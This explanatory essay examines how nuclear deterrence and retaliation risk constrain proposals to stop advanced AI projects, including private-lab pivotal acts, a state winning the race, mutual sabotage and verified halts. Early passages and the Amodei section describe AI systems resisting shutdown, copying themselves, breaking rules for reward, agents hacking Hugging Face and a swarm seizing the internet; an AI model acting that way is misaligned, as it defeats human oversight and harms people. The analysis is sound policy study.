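# How the risk of nuclear war shapes plans to restrain advanced AI

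## Why nuclear weapons matter to plans for stopping AI projects

Some plans for keeping advanced AI safe depend on stopping other people from building it. People who propose these plans worry about superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No ASI exists yet, but several companies want to build one. Daryl Kimball reports in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that a group of leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems took over this research, each generation could speed up the development of the next, and AI might go from human-level to far superhuman ability in months. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

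The argument that a single AI project anywhere could endanger everyone starts with how developers train AI systems. They reward a system for doing what they want but cannot see why it does it, so it may have goals that nobody chose. More resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist shutdown. It could copy itself across the internet, break into critical systems or persuade people to leave it running. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set out this reasoning in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They add that today's systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing among other evidence the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. National borders would give little protection. Hendrycks, Schmidt and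 Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state losing control of its AI jeopardises the security of all the others.

The case for stopping every project also depends on a further claim by Rendall and colleagues, that humans could stop a rogue AI only before it became superintelligent. Anyone who thinks that good defences, or other AI systems under human control, could contain a rogue superintelligence will see less need to stop every project. Experts also disagree about the underlying danger. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

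A plan to stop every AI project has to cover those in the United States and China, the two countries at the forefront of AI. Both have nuclear weapons, as do seven other countries. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the nine countries held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 4,000 of these were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and more than 2,000 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China had about 620 warheads, most of them in storage, and is adding more.

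### What nuclear deterrence protects

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by making the action look too harmful to the adversary or too unlikely to succeed. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained this in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk. The ability to retaliate depends more on how many weapons would survive an attack than on how many a country owns. The United States therefore spreads its forces over land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that misses even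 one submarine may gain the attacker nothing.

A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. Strategists call a perfect one a "splendid first strike". An attacker might also try to cut the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences capable of intercepting any surviving missiles. Analysts disagree about whether advanced AI could make any of these methods reliable. As long as none of them is, each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD).

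Nuclear weapons change how strong and weak countries deal with each other. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon likens conflict between major powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, where size and strength decide. He likens conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the one with the bigger army. North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet the United States has had no noticeable success in coercing it to give up its weapons programme.

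Nuclear weapons protect only things for which a state would plausibly risk nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. Even an attack on a nuclear-armed country's soil does not automatically lead to a nuclear reply. In May 2025 India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, and the fighting stayed conventional and lasted only days, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Much of the dispute over AI strategy is about whether a government would risk nuclear war to protect a national AI programme.

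Any confrontation over AI would also begin with fewer rules on nuclear weapons than a decade ago. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended that May without an agreed outcome document.

### Retaliation, refusal and preventive attack

Nuclear weapons affect AI strategy in three ways that discussions of "nuclear risk" often conflate. The most direct is retaliation. If someone disables a country's AI programme, by cyberattack or by bombing its data centres, the country could respond with force. Anyone who tries to stop other people's projects faces this danger, and it grows with the scale of the effort. Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United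 States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A cyberattack might require less force, if it worked.

If one state built superintelligence first and ordered the rest to shut down their AI projects, a country with a secure second strike could refuse without attacking anyone. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if deterrence holds, the loser of the AI race would lose much of its power to project force abroad but could still defend its own territory. Similarly, Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but very little ability to coerce it on matters it cares about. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the opposite view, that a long enough lead in AI would give one country a lasting advantage over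 all others. It quotes the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects the military side of that advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than to counter an imminent assault. In a race to build advanced AI, the target would be the country in the lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that foreign governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to keep the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. Because governments act on the threats they perceive, they might do so even if such an advantage were technically impossible. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither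 attack took place, so these precedents are stronger evidence that frightened people will discuss preventive attacks than that they will carry them out.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a government would go to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, and they note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. In support they cite *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely. But they do not rule out such a war, because the United States ran a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a rival would be most tempted to attack if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

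The remedies for these dangers can work against each other. A lead that would overcome a rival's refusal might also provoke a preventive attack. A promise to leave foreign data centres alone would lower the risk of retaliation but would not reassure a rival that fears domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that an AI race and a regime of mutual sabotage would each raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but they could not determine which would raise it more.

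### The argument against acting alone

The retaliation problem gives rise to a general argument against any single actor shutting down everyone else's AI projects. It has four premises:

1. The act must disable AI projects in nuclear-armed states.
2. Those states would notice, and would know whom to blame.
3. They would treat the act as an attack on their vital interests.
4. Enough of their nuclear arsenals would survive for them to retaliate.

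Acting alone therefore risks nuclear war, unless the actor has an enormous power advantage, the target consents, or a stable standoff keeps anyone from trying.

Premise 1 follows from where the leading projects are. An actor could try to get around it by cutting off the supply of AI chips, which would slow future projects but leave the chips already installed in American and Chinese data centres running. As Miles Brundage describes in his chapter of the 2025 Perry World House volume, that supply runs largely through American designers and through factories and toolmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Taiwan is also a place where a war between the United States and China could start.

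The evidence for premise 2 is thin. Covert sabotage can look like a technical fault, and Rendall and colleagues themselves worry that a state could enter a crisis unaware of the damage from a clandestine cyberattack. Still, a country whose advanced AI projects all kept failing would hardly blame bad luck, and it would first suspect whoever still had a working project. It might also blame the wrong party. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts reacting to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A private lab that acted without Washington's knowledge could therefore provoke retaliation against the United States.

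The best documentary support for premise 3 comes from Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* reports that in late 2024 Russia revised its doctrine to reserve the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to its sovereignty and territorial integrity. The 2020 version referred to threats to the very existence of the state. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2024) finds that Moscow now counts economic autonomy and control over its information space as part of sovereignty, and on that reading the destruction of a national AI industry could qualify. Several nuclear-armed states appear to be lowering their threshold for use, according to the summary of SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*. But governments write doctrine partly to frighten, and vague wording leaves them free to do nothing. Pakistan's restraint in 2025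 is evidence against the premise.

Premise 4 is currently the most secure of the four, because a small number of surviving weapons would be enough. Patell and Guest observe that to gain a decisive advantage, an actor would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below the level its leaders find unacceptable, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. But the plans assume an actor with AI far more advanced than today's, so the current survivability of submarines and mobile launchers doesn't show whether enough weapons would survive an attack by that actor.

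The argument matters even if its premises are fairly doubtful. Someone who accepts premise 1 and gives each of the other three even odds, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold, would put the chance that all four hold at one in eight. Even if they all hold, leaders might decline to launch. One in eight is far from certain war, but it is still a lot of risk to accept on behalf of everyone else.

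The four premises would apply to a government that attacked foreign AI projects on its own as much as to a private company, so a preference for states over companies needs other reasons as well.

### Capability margin and political legitimacy

One of two measures for comparing the alternatives is capability margin, which is how far an actor's AI-enabled power must exceed that of everyone who could resist or retaliate if the actor's plan is to work. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries in many ways but leave their nuclear deterrents intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to one state's will. Subnuclear dominance would not remove the danger of retaliation or refusal, and only a strategic monopoly would satisfy the "enormous margin" exception in the argument above.

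The size of that margin is partly a political judgement. If AI allowed an attacker to eliminate 90 percent of an enemy's warheads, China would be left with about 60, or Russia with some 440 of the roughly 4,400 in its military stockpile, based on Kristensen and Korda's estimates. Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that most academic specialists think this many surviving warheads would make the advantage close to meaningless. Proponents of damage limitation, a rival school long influential in American policy, see a real difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. A government that shares their view might act on a margin that others would consider suicidal.

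Political legitimacy means the lawful authority, consent and outside recognition that lead others to accept an action rather than fight it. It mainly affects premise 3, because the same act can look like aggression or enforcement. Brundage, in the 2025 Perry World House volume, distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from a coalition's threat of force against a state that has violated well-defined safety standards. Legitimacy can replace some of the margin, because there is no need to overpower a target that accepts the rule. Recognition by third parties helps less if the target never agreed to the rule.

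Strategists have proposed four main ways to restrain advanced AI. A private lab could use powerful AI to carry out a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. The stock example is destroying the world's AI chips. A state or coalition of states could win the AI race and then enforce restraint on everyone else. Rival states could hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance, which Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Or governments could agree to stop and rely on verification, in which each party checks that the others are complying.

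## A private lab stops its rivals on its own

The best-known case for a pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI but within a few years came to see it as a threat. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons why he expects everyone to be killed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most kinds of thinking. Much of the list concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. In points 4 to 7, he argues that a lab that solved alignment would still have to deal with everyone else who could build AGI.

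Yudkowsky argues that weaker and weaker actors will become able to build a dangerous AI system, because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He guesses that two years after the leading actor could destroy the world, five others could do so too. If all the leaders held back, he says, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

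Yudkowsky argues that a careful lab has to use its AI to stop careless competitors, and that building something weak and safe is not enough. He compares a harmless AI to a sponge, which is also safe but would not prevent a competitor from destroying the world six months later.

He also argues that this act cannot be small. People can't stop every dangerous project today without powerful AI, because the rivals who don't want to be stopped are about as capable as they are. An AI that could overcome those rivals would have to do things that humans cannot, so it would be too powerful for weakness to keep it safe. One of his examples of an act that is too weak is using a language model to improve public debate on social media, which he thinks would be pleasant but would not stop any dangerous project.

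Yudkowsky's usual example of a sufficient act is "burn all GPUs", the graphics chips that do much of the world's AI computing. He says he does not advocate it. Tiny machines would have to find chips all over the world, and he considers an AI that could direct them needlessly difficult to align. He uses the example as a mild overestimate of the power a lab would need. Someone with a plan for a safe AI can ask whether the plan would still work for an AI able to burn all GPUs, and Yudkowsky thinks many plans would not. He expects the public to find every real pivotal act unacceptable, so he chose an example he could disown. But he did not name the act he would prefer, so nobody can check how much force it would take or against whom.

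### Why planning to act alone may backfire

Two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised this kind of plan in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had heard dozens of people argue, at least a dozen of them seriously, that the first lab to build a safe AGI should forcibly shut down all the others. They had in mind force that need not kill anyone, such as hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending small robots to wreck their hardware, flooding the media with campaigns against them, or threatening to do such things.

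Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that one unsafe project would probably do so if the world let every project continue. But he denies that the lab must therefore stop the others itself. A company would probably develop other surprising abilities on the way to AGI, and it could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. They could then help bring in regulation. This directly answers Yudkowsky's claim that human effort cannot stop the rivals, because it assumes that some opponents might change their minds.

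Most of the harm that Critch describes would begin years before anyone destroyed a chip. A lab with such a plan has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with them. As the team grows, its members will also start to distrust one another. If they obtain a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Employees also change jobs, so competitors will hear about the plan. Those competitors will fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will race harder and take more risks to develop the technology first.

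Critch objects to AI labs planning to destroy hardware, but not to destroying hardware in principle. He thinks humanity should be able to shut down AI equipment in an emergency, such as an irresponsible nation building AGI unsafely. Neither of his two posts discusses what would happen if that nation had nuclear weapons.

In the second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch offers an alternative. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can send out electromagnetic pulses to disable equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part and installed it in their own jurisdictions. He expects a process to be safer because it changes the world piece by piece,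 and easier because it doesn't keep alarming people that one group is trying to change everything. He doesn't predict that it will succeed, and says the immune system is only a placeholder.

### Replies to Critch

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer. He asked who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to be monitored. Another commenter asked what the system would do if it were in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. That question nearly raises the problem of nuclear retaliation, which spreading the work over many institutions solves only if the nuclear-armed states are among them.

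Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed the discussion of processes but objected that Critch made it disreputable to talk about pivotal acts. He argued that even someone who saw only a 10 percent chance that humanity would need such an act should want people to have thought about it carefully. Bensinger also distinguished between a plan that is unlikely to cause a disaster and a plan that is unlikely to be followed by one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he wrote, American regulators who blocked tests reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. He feared that committees and extra steps would similarly slow the most careful AI projects, which he already expected to be slower than the careless ones.

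The two camps disagreed mainly about what else might work, and less about whether force was desirable. One participant put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2 to 5 percent. Bensinger gave about the same odds that, if the future is saved, a pivotal process will be what saves it. Neither derived the figure from anything. A commenter on Critch's first post said the main disagreement was over whether anyone could persuade global institutions to act. The commenter pointed out that calling the matter the United Nations' job does little good if you have no way to make the United Nations care.

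Another commenter challenged both camps by asking why the first safe AGI could not simply protect people. It could develop vaccines against engineered viruses, help rivals reach compromises, and shut down only the AI systems that attacked. This would violate far fewer norms than destroying everybody's hardware in advance. The approach would fail if attackers had a large enough advantage over defenders, and the commenter conceded that they often do.

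### No arsenal and no government behind it

Yudkowsky has acknowledged that he has no political plan for a pivotal act. In an online exchange about melting all GPUs, a questioner predicted that unless a major government backed the team, the nearest authority would immediately arrest its members and confiscate their AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he could not see how the world would realistically get into that position, and that he did not expect the big labs' owners or home governments to knowingly go along. The nearest he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. The questioner doubted that Singapore would be enough, because a small state that had just destroyed vast amounts of other people's property would come under enormous pressure, and larger states would be tempted to seize the AGI. Yudkowsky thought this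 problem looked much less impossible than alignment, but he did not know how to solve it.

He wrote that machines that could find and melt the world's GPU farms could probably melt other things as well, or credibly threaten to. If those other things included missiles, submarines and launch systems, the lab would hold a strategic monopoly and would not have to fear retaliation. But an AI might wreck all the data centres and still miss some of the submarines, which are much harder to find.

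The lab would then face nuclear-armed states that had lost their AI programmes but still had their weapons. It would have no arsenal to deter them, and any retaliation would fall on its host country. If that were the United States, American nuclear weapons would offer some protection, because an attacker would risk a counterattack. Washington could also disavow the lab, arrest its staff and offer compensation. Foreign leaders might not believe the disavowal, as the Chinese reaction to AlphaGo suggests. They would also see that the only advanced AI still running was in the United States. Retaliation could not bring back the lost chips, but fear of what the surviving AI would do next might still push leaders toward force.

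To avoid this, the lab could try to disable every rival project and every means of retaliation at once, before any government could respond. It could not practise, because, as Yudkowsky notes in *AGI Ruin*, nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs without people noticing. Partial success might be worse than total failure, since a damaged rival would still have a programme to protect and would know that the lab was hostile.

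The lab could instead try to stay undetected by making each failure look like an accident. But rivals would replace what they lost, so the sabotage would have to go on for years. In the GPU exchange, other participants pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work and that chip designers might learn to disguise AI chips from the machines searching for them. If the lab needed 20 covert operations, each with an independent 95 percent chance of remaining untraced, it would have only about a 36 percent chance of completing all 20 untraced. Staff turnover, which Critch raised, makes the odds worse because a single former employee could reveal the whole campaign.

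A commenter on Critch's first post proposed a trade-off between technical and political ability, which correspond to capability margin and political legitimacy. Someone with unlimited technical ability would need no political ability, and vice versa, but any realistic plan needs some of both. Critch welcomed the idea. A private lab acting alone has almost no political legitimacy. It has no legal authority to destroy foreign property, no consent from the targets, and probably no consent from its own government. Its capability margin must therefore be large enough to overcome its home country's police and armed forces as well as every foreign state, which is more than a government would need for the same act.

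That requirement makes alignment harder in the way Yudkowsky describes it. He believes that developers must get alignment right on their first attempt at a dangerous level of capability, and nuclear weapons raise the level at which a lab would have to make that attempt. If stronger AI is more dangerous to operate, each extra task calls for a more dangerous system, whether the task is disarming submarines, hiding the evidence or holding off the lab's own government.

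### Why MIRI turned to governments

This argument suggests that the danger of nuclear war might have led supporters of pivotal acts to put their hopes in states instead. MIRI is the obvious test case, because it moved from technical research to campaigning for an international halt. Explaining the move in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that until recently the obstacles to an international agreement had looked so great that MIRI placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI. That plan is close to a pivotal act, though he did not call it one.

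Bourgon gives two reasons for the change. The first is that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. Its leaders had concluded in 2020 that the research programme they began in 2017 had largely failed, and some of the staff then found OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more capable than they had expected. The second is that the public and policymakers were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an enforced worldwide halt, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Even so, Bourgon considered policy work "very unlikely to save us" and chose it because every other plan he knew of looked worse.

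These reasons do not include fear of retaliation. Bourgon mentions nuclear war only once, when quoting a public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) briefly gives the same two reasons. MIRI may have had motives it didn't publish, so these documents can't rule out a private worry about war. But Yudkowsky already believed in 2022 that pivotal acts were politically unacceptable, and he defended the concept anyway. His list from that year also allowed for a complete global halt as the only way to lift the deadline. By 2024 MIRI had come to think that a halt was slightly less hopeless than the technical route.

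Critch worried instead about distrust and racing between labs, and about what such a plan would do to the people who adopted it. He came closest to discussing nuclear risk in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, where he said that a shared effort would create safer dynamics between labs and militaries.

### Amodei's call for coordination

Statements from the heads of leading labs are weaker evidence of a retreat from unilateral plans, because these leaders do not seem to have held such plans. Critch wrote in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not appear to support pivotal acts. By 2026, however, Anthropic was saying publicly that it could not slow the field down alone. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the company saw little use in a pause by one lab, because it would only change which lab led. A credible slowdown would require several leading labs in several countries to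 stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in September for slower improvement in AI capabilities, though not for a halt to training. Two developments had convinced him. The first was that since about that summer AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, which he feared could outrun human control. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet.

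His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Outside evaluators inside each lab.** Each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
- **Coordination among labs in democracies.** The companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei says that some forms of this are legally difficult and will need government support.
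- **Coordination between states.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Neither of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down involves nuclear retaliation. He also hopes coordination will let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or the American lead. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage he thinks Amodei wants. In Fortune's 2026 coverage of the labs' earlier appeals to Washington, some experts suggest a deal resembling nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and verification.

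Amodei's plan involves no force, but Karpf (2026) still questions its legitimacy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If outsiders distrust a company that invites inspectors in and asks its competitors to do the same, they would hardly accept one that destroyed its competitors' hardware.

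Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), counts five proposed principles, including a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic can adopt such a limit itself, but only a government could impose it on Anthropic's competitors, and only on those within its reach.

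## A state or coalition wins the race and enforces restraint

Some strategists want a government, usually the United States with its allies, to build superintelligence first and use the lead to set rules for everyone else. They favour a government over a private lab because it can compel companies on its own territory and has spies and armed forces. The United States also has nuclear weapons, which could deter attacks on its data centres.

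Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligent AI could squeeze decades of military research into a few years. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. In the 100-hour ground war, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison supports his claim only for conventional war.

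He also wants the lead for safety reasons. Developers might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they can still control their systems. A country with a two-year lead could pause that long and stay ahead, but a two-month lead would be too short.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". The United States and the Soviet Union could reduce their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that secretly broke an AI treaty could overtake everyone else before they reacted.

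He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on its own AI. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries gave up the bomb and received help with civilian nuclear power. But that regime let five countries, including China, keep their nuclear weapons, so it is a good precedent for keeping weaker countries out of a race but not for stopping an equal.

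### Why a government rather than a company

In another essay, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks the leading labs might merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and Congress might supply trillions of dollars for chips and power. He doesn't expect the government to nationalise the labs outright.

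He gives several reasons for putting a government in charge. Only a state could protect the technology from Chinese spies, who he thinks could easily steal it from today's labs. Superintelligence would also be a weapon, and he does not want a chief executive to command one powerful enough to overthrow the government. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American military power, whereas the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Finally, a state could defend the data centres and enforce limits on other countries' projects.

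He expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrents, and he would prefer a government to a start-up even if no other country had nuclear weapons. His reasons therefore do not include fear of nuclear retaliation for stopping those projects.

### Support for a national project since 2024

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race.

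Support for winning the race continued into 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg for measures that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Dario Amodei argued in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and his 2026 plan for slowing progress is still meant to preserve the American lead. An article from Marine Corps University, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, urges the free world to win the AGI race while averting the existential risks that any winner would still face.

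Most of these statements cover only the first half of Aschenbrenner's plan, winning the race, and do not commit the United States to using its lead to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead this way, because it has shown little concern about alignment.

Other writers have begun to work out how a national project might operate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covers issues including protection against espionage, the chain of command and who would own the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out seven features meant to reduce the risks if the US government took direct control of AGI development.

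So far the US government has not acted as Aschenbrenner expected. A review of his forecasts, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that the United States has loosened its export controls. Rendall and colleagues cite Nvidia's H200 chips, which the United States has allowed into China under certain conditions. They also see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence. But Aschenbrenner's dates for a government project have not yet passed.

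### Sharing the project among several countries

Aschenbrenner wants two circles of partners. The inner circle would resemble the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. It would include Britain for DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their role in making chips, and other democratic allies for their industry. Countries in the outer circle, including some that are not democracies, would give up their own superintelligence projects in exchange for a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them.

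*An international project to develop AGI*, published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a more equal version of this approach. It tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies that includes the United States to a purely American project, regulated private companies or a project led by the United Nations. A companion piece, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, says that a coalition would find it harder to keep secrets than a national project because it would have more members. A UN project would have more legitimacy than the coalition and a better chance of including China, but it would be harder to set up, require more concessions to authoritarian countries and risk deadlock in the Security Council.

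History supports the worry about secrets. Klaus Fuchs, one of the spies who gave the Manhattan Project's designs to the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos with the British team.

Other proposals are modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund and govern together. CERN is a useful model for sharing costs and control, but its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. An AI project that published its results would soon lose its lead. Others would put most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities under an international body and give each member country the means to halt dangerous work there. This would protect members from one another, but it would also let any one of them stop the project.

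Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. Countries outside the project would then have no say in how it ruled them, which gives them a reason to join it or, if they can't, to stop it.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn the case for racing against itself. They grant its two main assumptions without defending either: the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. Their argument then runs as follows:

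1. For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence must defeat nuclear deterrence, and it must arrive suddenly. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up.
2. A nuclear-armed rival that understood this would see the leader's project as a threat to its survival.
3. Once the leader had superintelligence, the rival could no longer resist, so it would have to act earlier.
4. It would therefore try to steal the technology or attack the project.

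Better security does not solve the leader's problem. If spies can get in, the rival keeps pace and the lead disappears, but keeping them out leaves the rival with force as its only option. Strict security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

The rival could attack data centres and chip factories without starting a full-scale nuclear war, which might destroy it as surely as losing the race. It could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or perhaps a few tactical nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman think that non-nuclear options make an attack more likely, because the rival may expect a milder response.

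They see three ways the leader might avoid this danger. The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing and the leader would have no reason to race. The leader might hide its progress, but the electricity use, construction and supply chains of such a large project would reveal it. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be close and the leader would not have the two-year margin that Aschenbrenner wants for safety.

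Aschenbrenner's plan has a serious problem, because the lead that gives developers time to be careful also gives China a reason to attack. He partly concedes this in a footnote, where he expects a "big incentive" to disable enemy computing clusters before anyone pulls irreversibly ahead.

The argument is weaker as a prediction that war will happen. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But real leaders may not take superintelligence as seriously as people playing a game about it do, which is one reason Rendall and colleagues doubt a preventive war would happen. The argument also does not apply to people who want a lead for economic or defensive reasons and do not expect it to overcome nuclear deterrence.

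### Other dangers of a race

A race could make nuclear war more likely even if nobody attacked an AI project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways this might happen in *Against racing to AGI*. Swarms of autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim felt it had to respond with force. AI could help one side find the other's submarines and missiles, or lead the other side to believe they had been found. Either could push both sides toward launching at the first ambiguous warning. As armed forces relied more on AI to make decisions, leaders would have less time to correct a mistake or call each other.

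Mutual deterrence by sabotage, the alternative they compare with racing, also has nuclear dangers. If AI companies became very good at keeping hackers and saboteurs out, only the threat of missiles would remain as a deterrent, and a country might fire them at a data centre because of faulty intelligence. They were right to leave open which course carries more nuclear risk, since the answer depends on how well future data centres withstand hacking and on how governments behave in a situation none has yet faced.

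Rendall and colleagues list three risks of a race: the United States could lose, the race could cause a war, or humans could lose control of AI. They add that AI power is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore go to war because each believed it was ahead.

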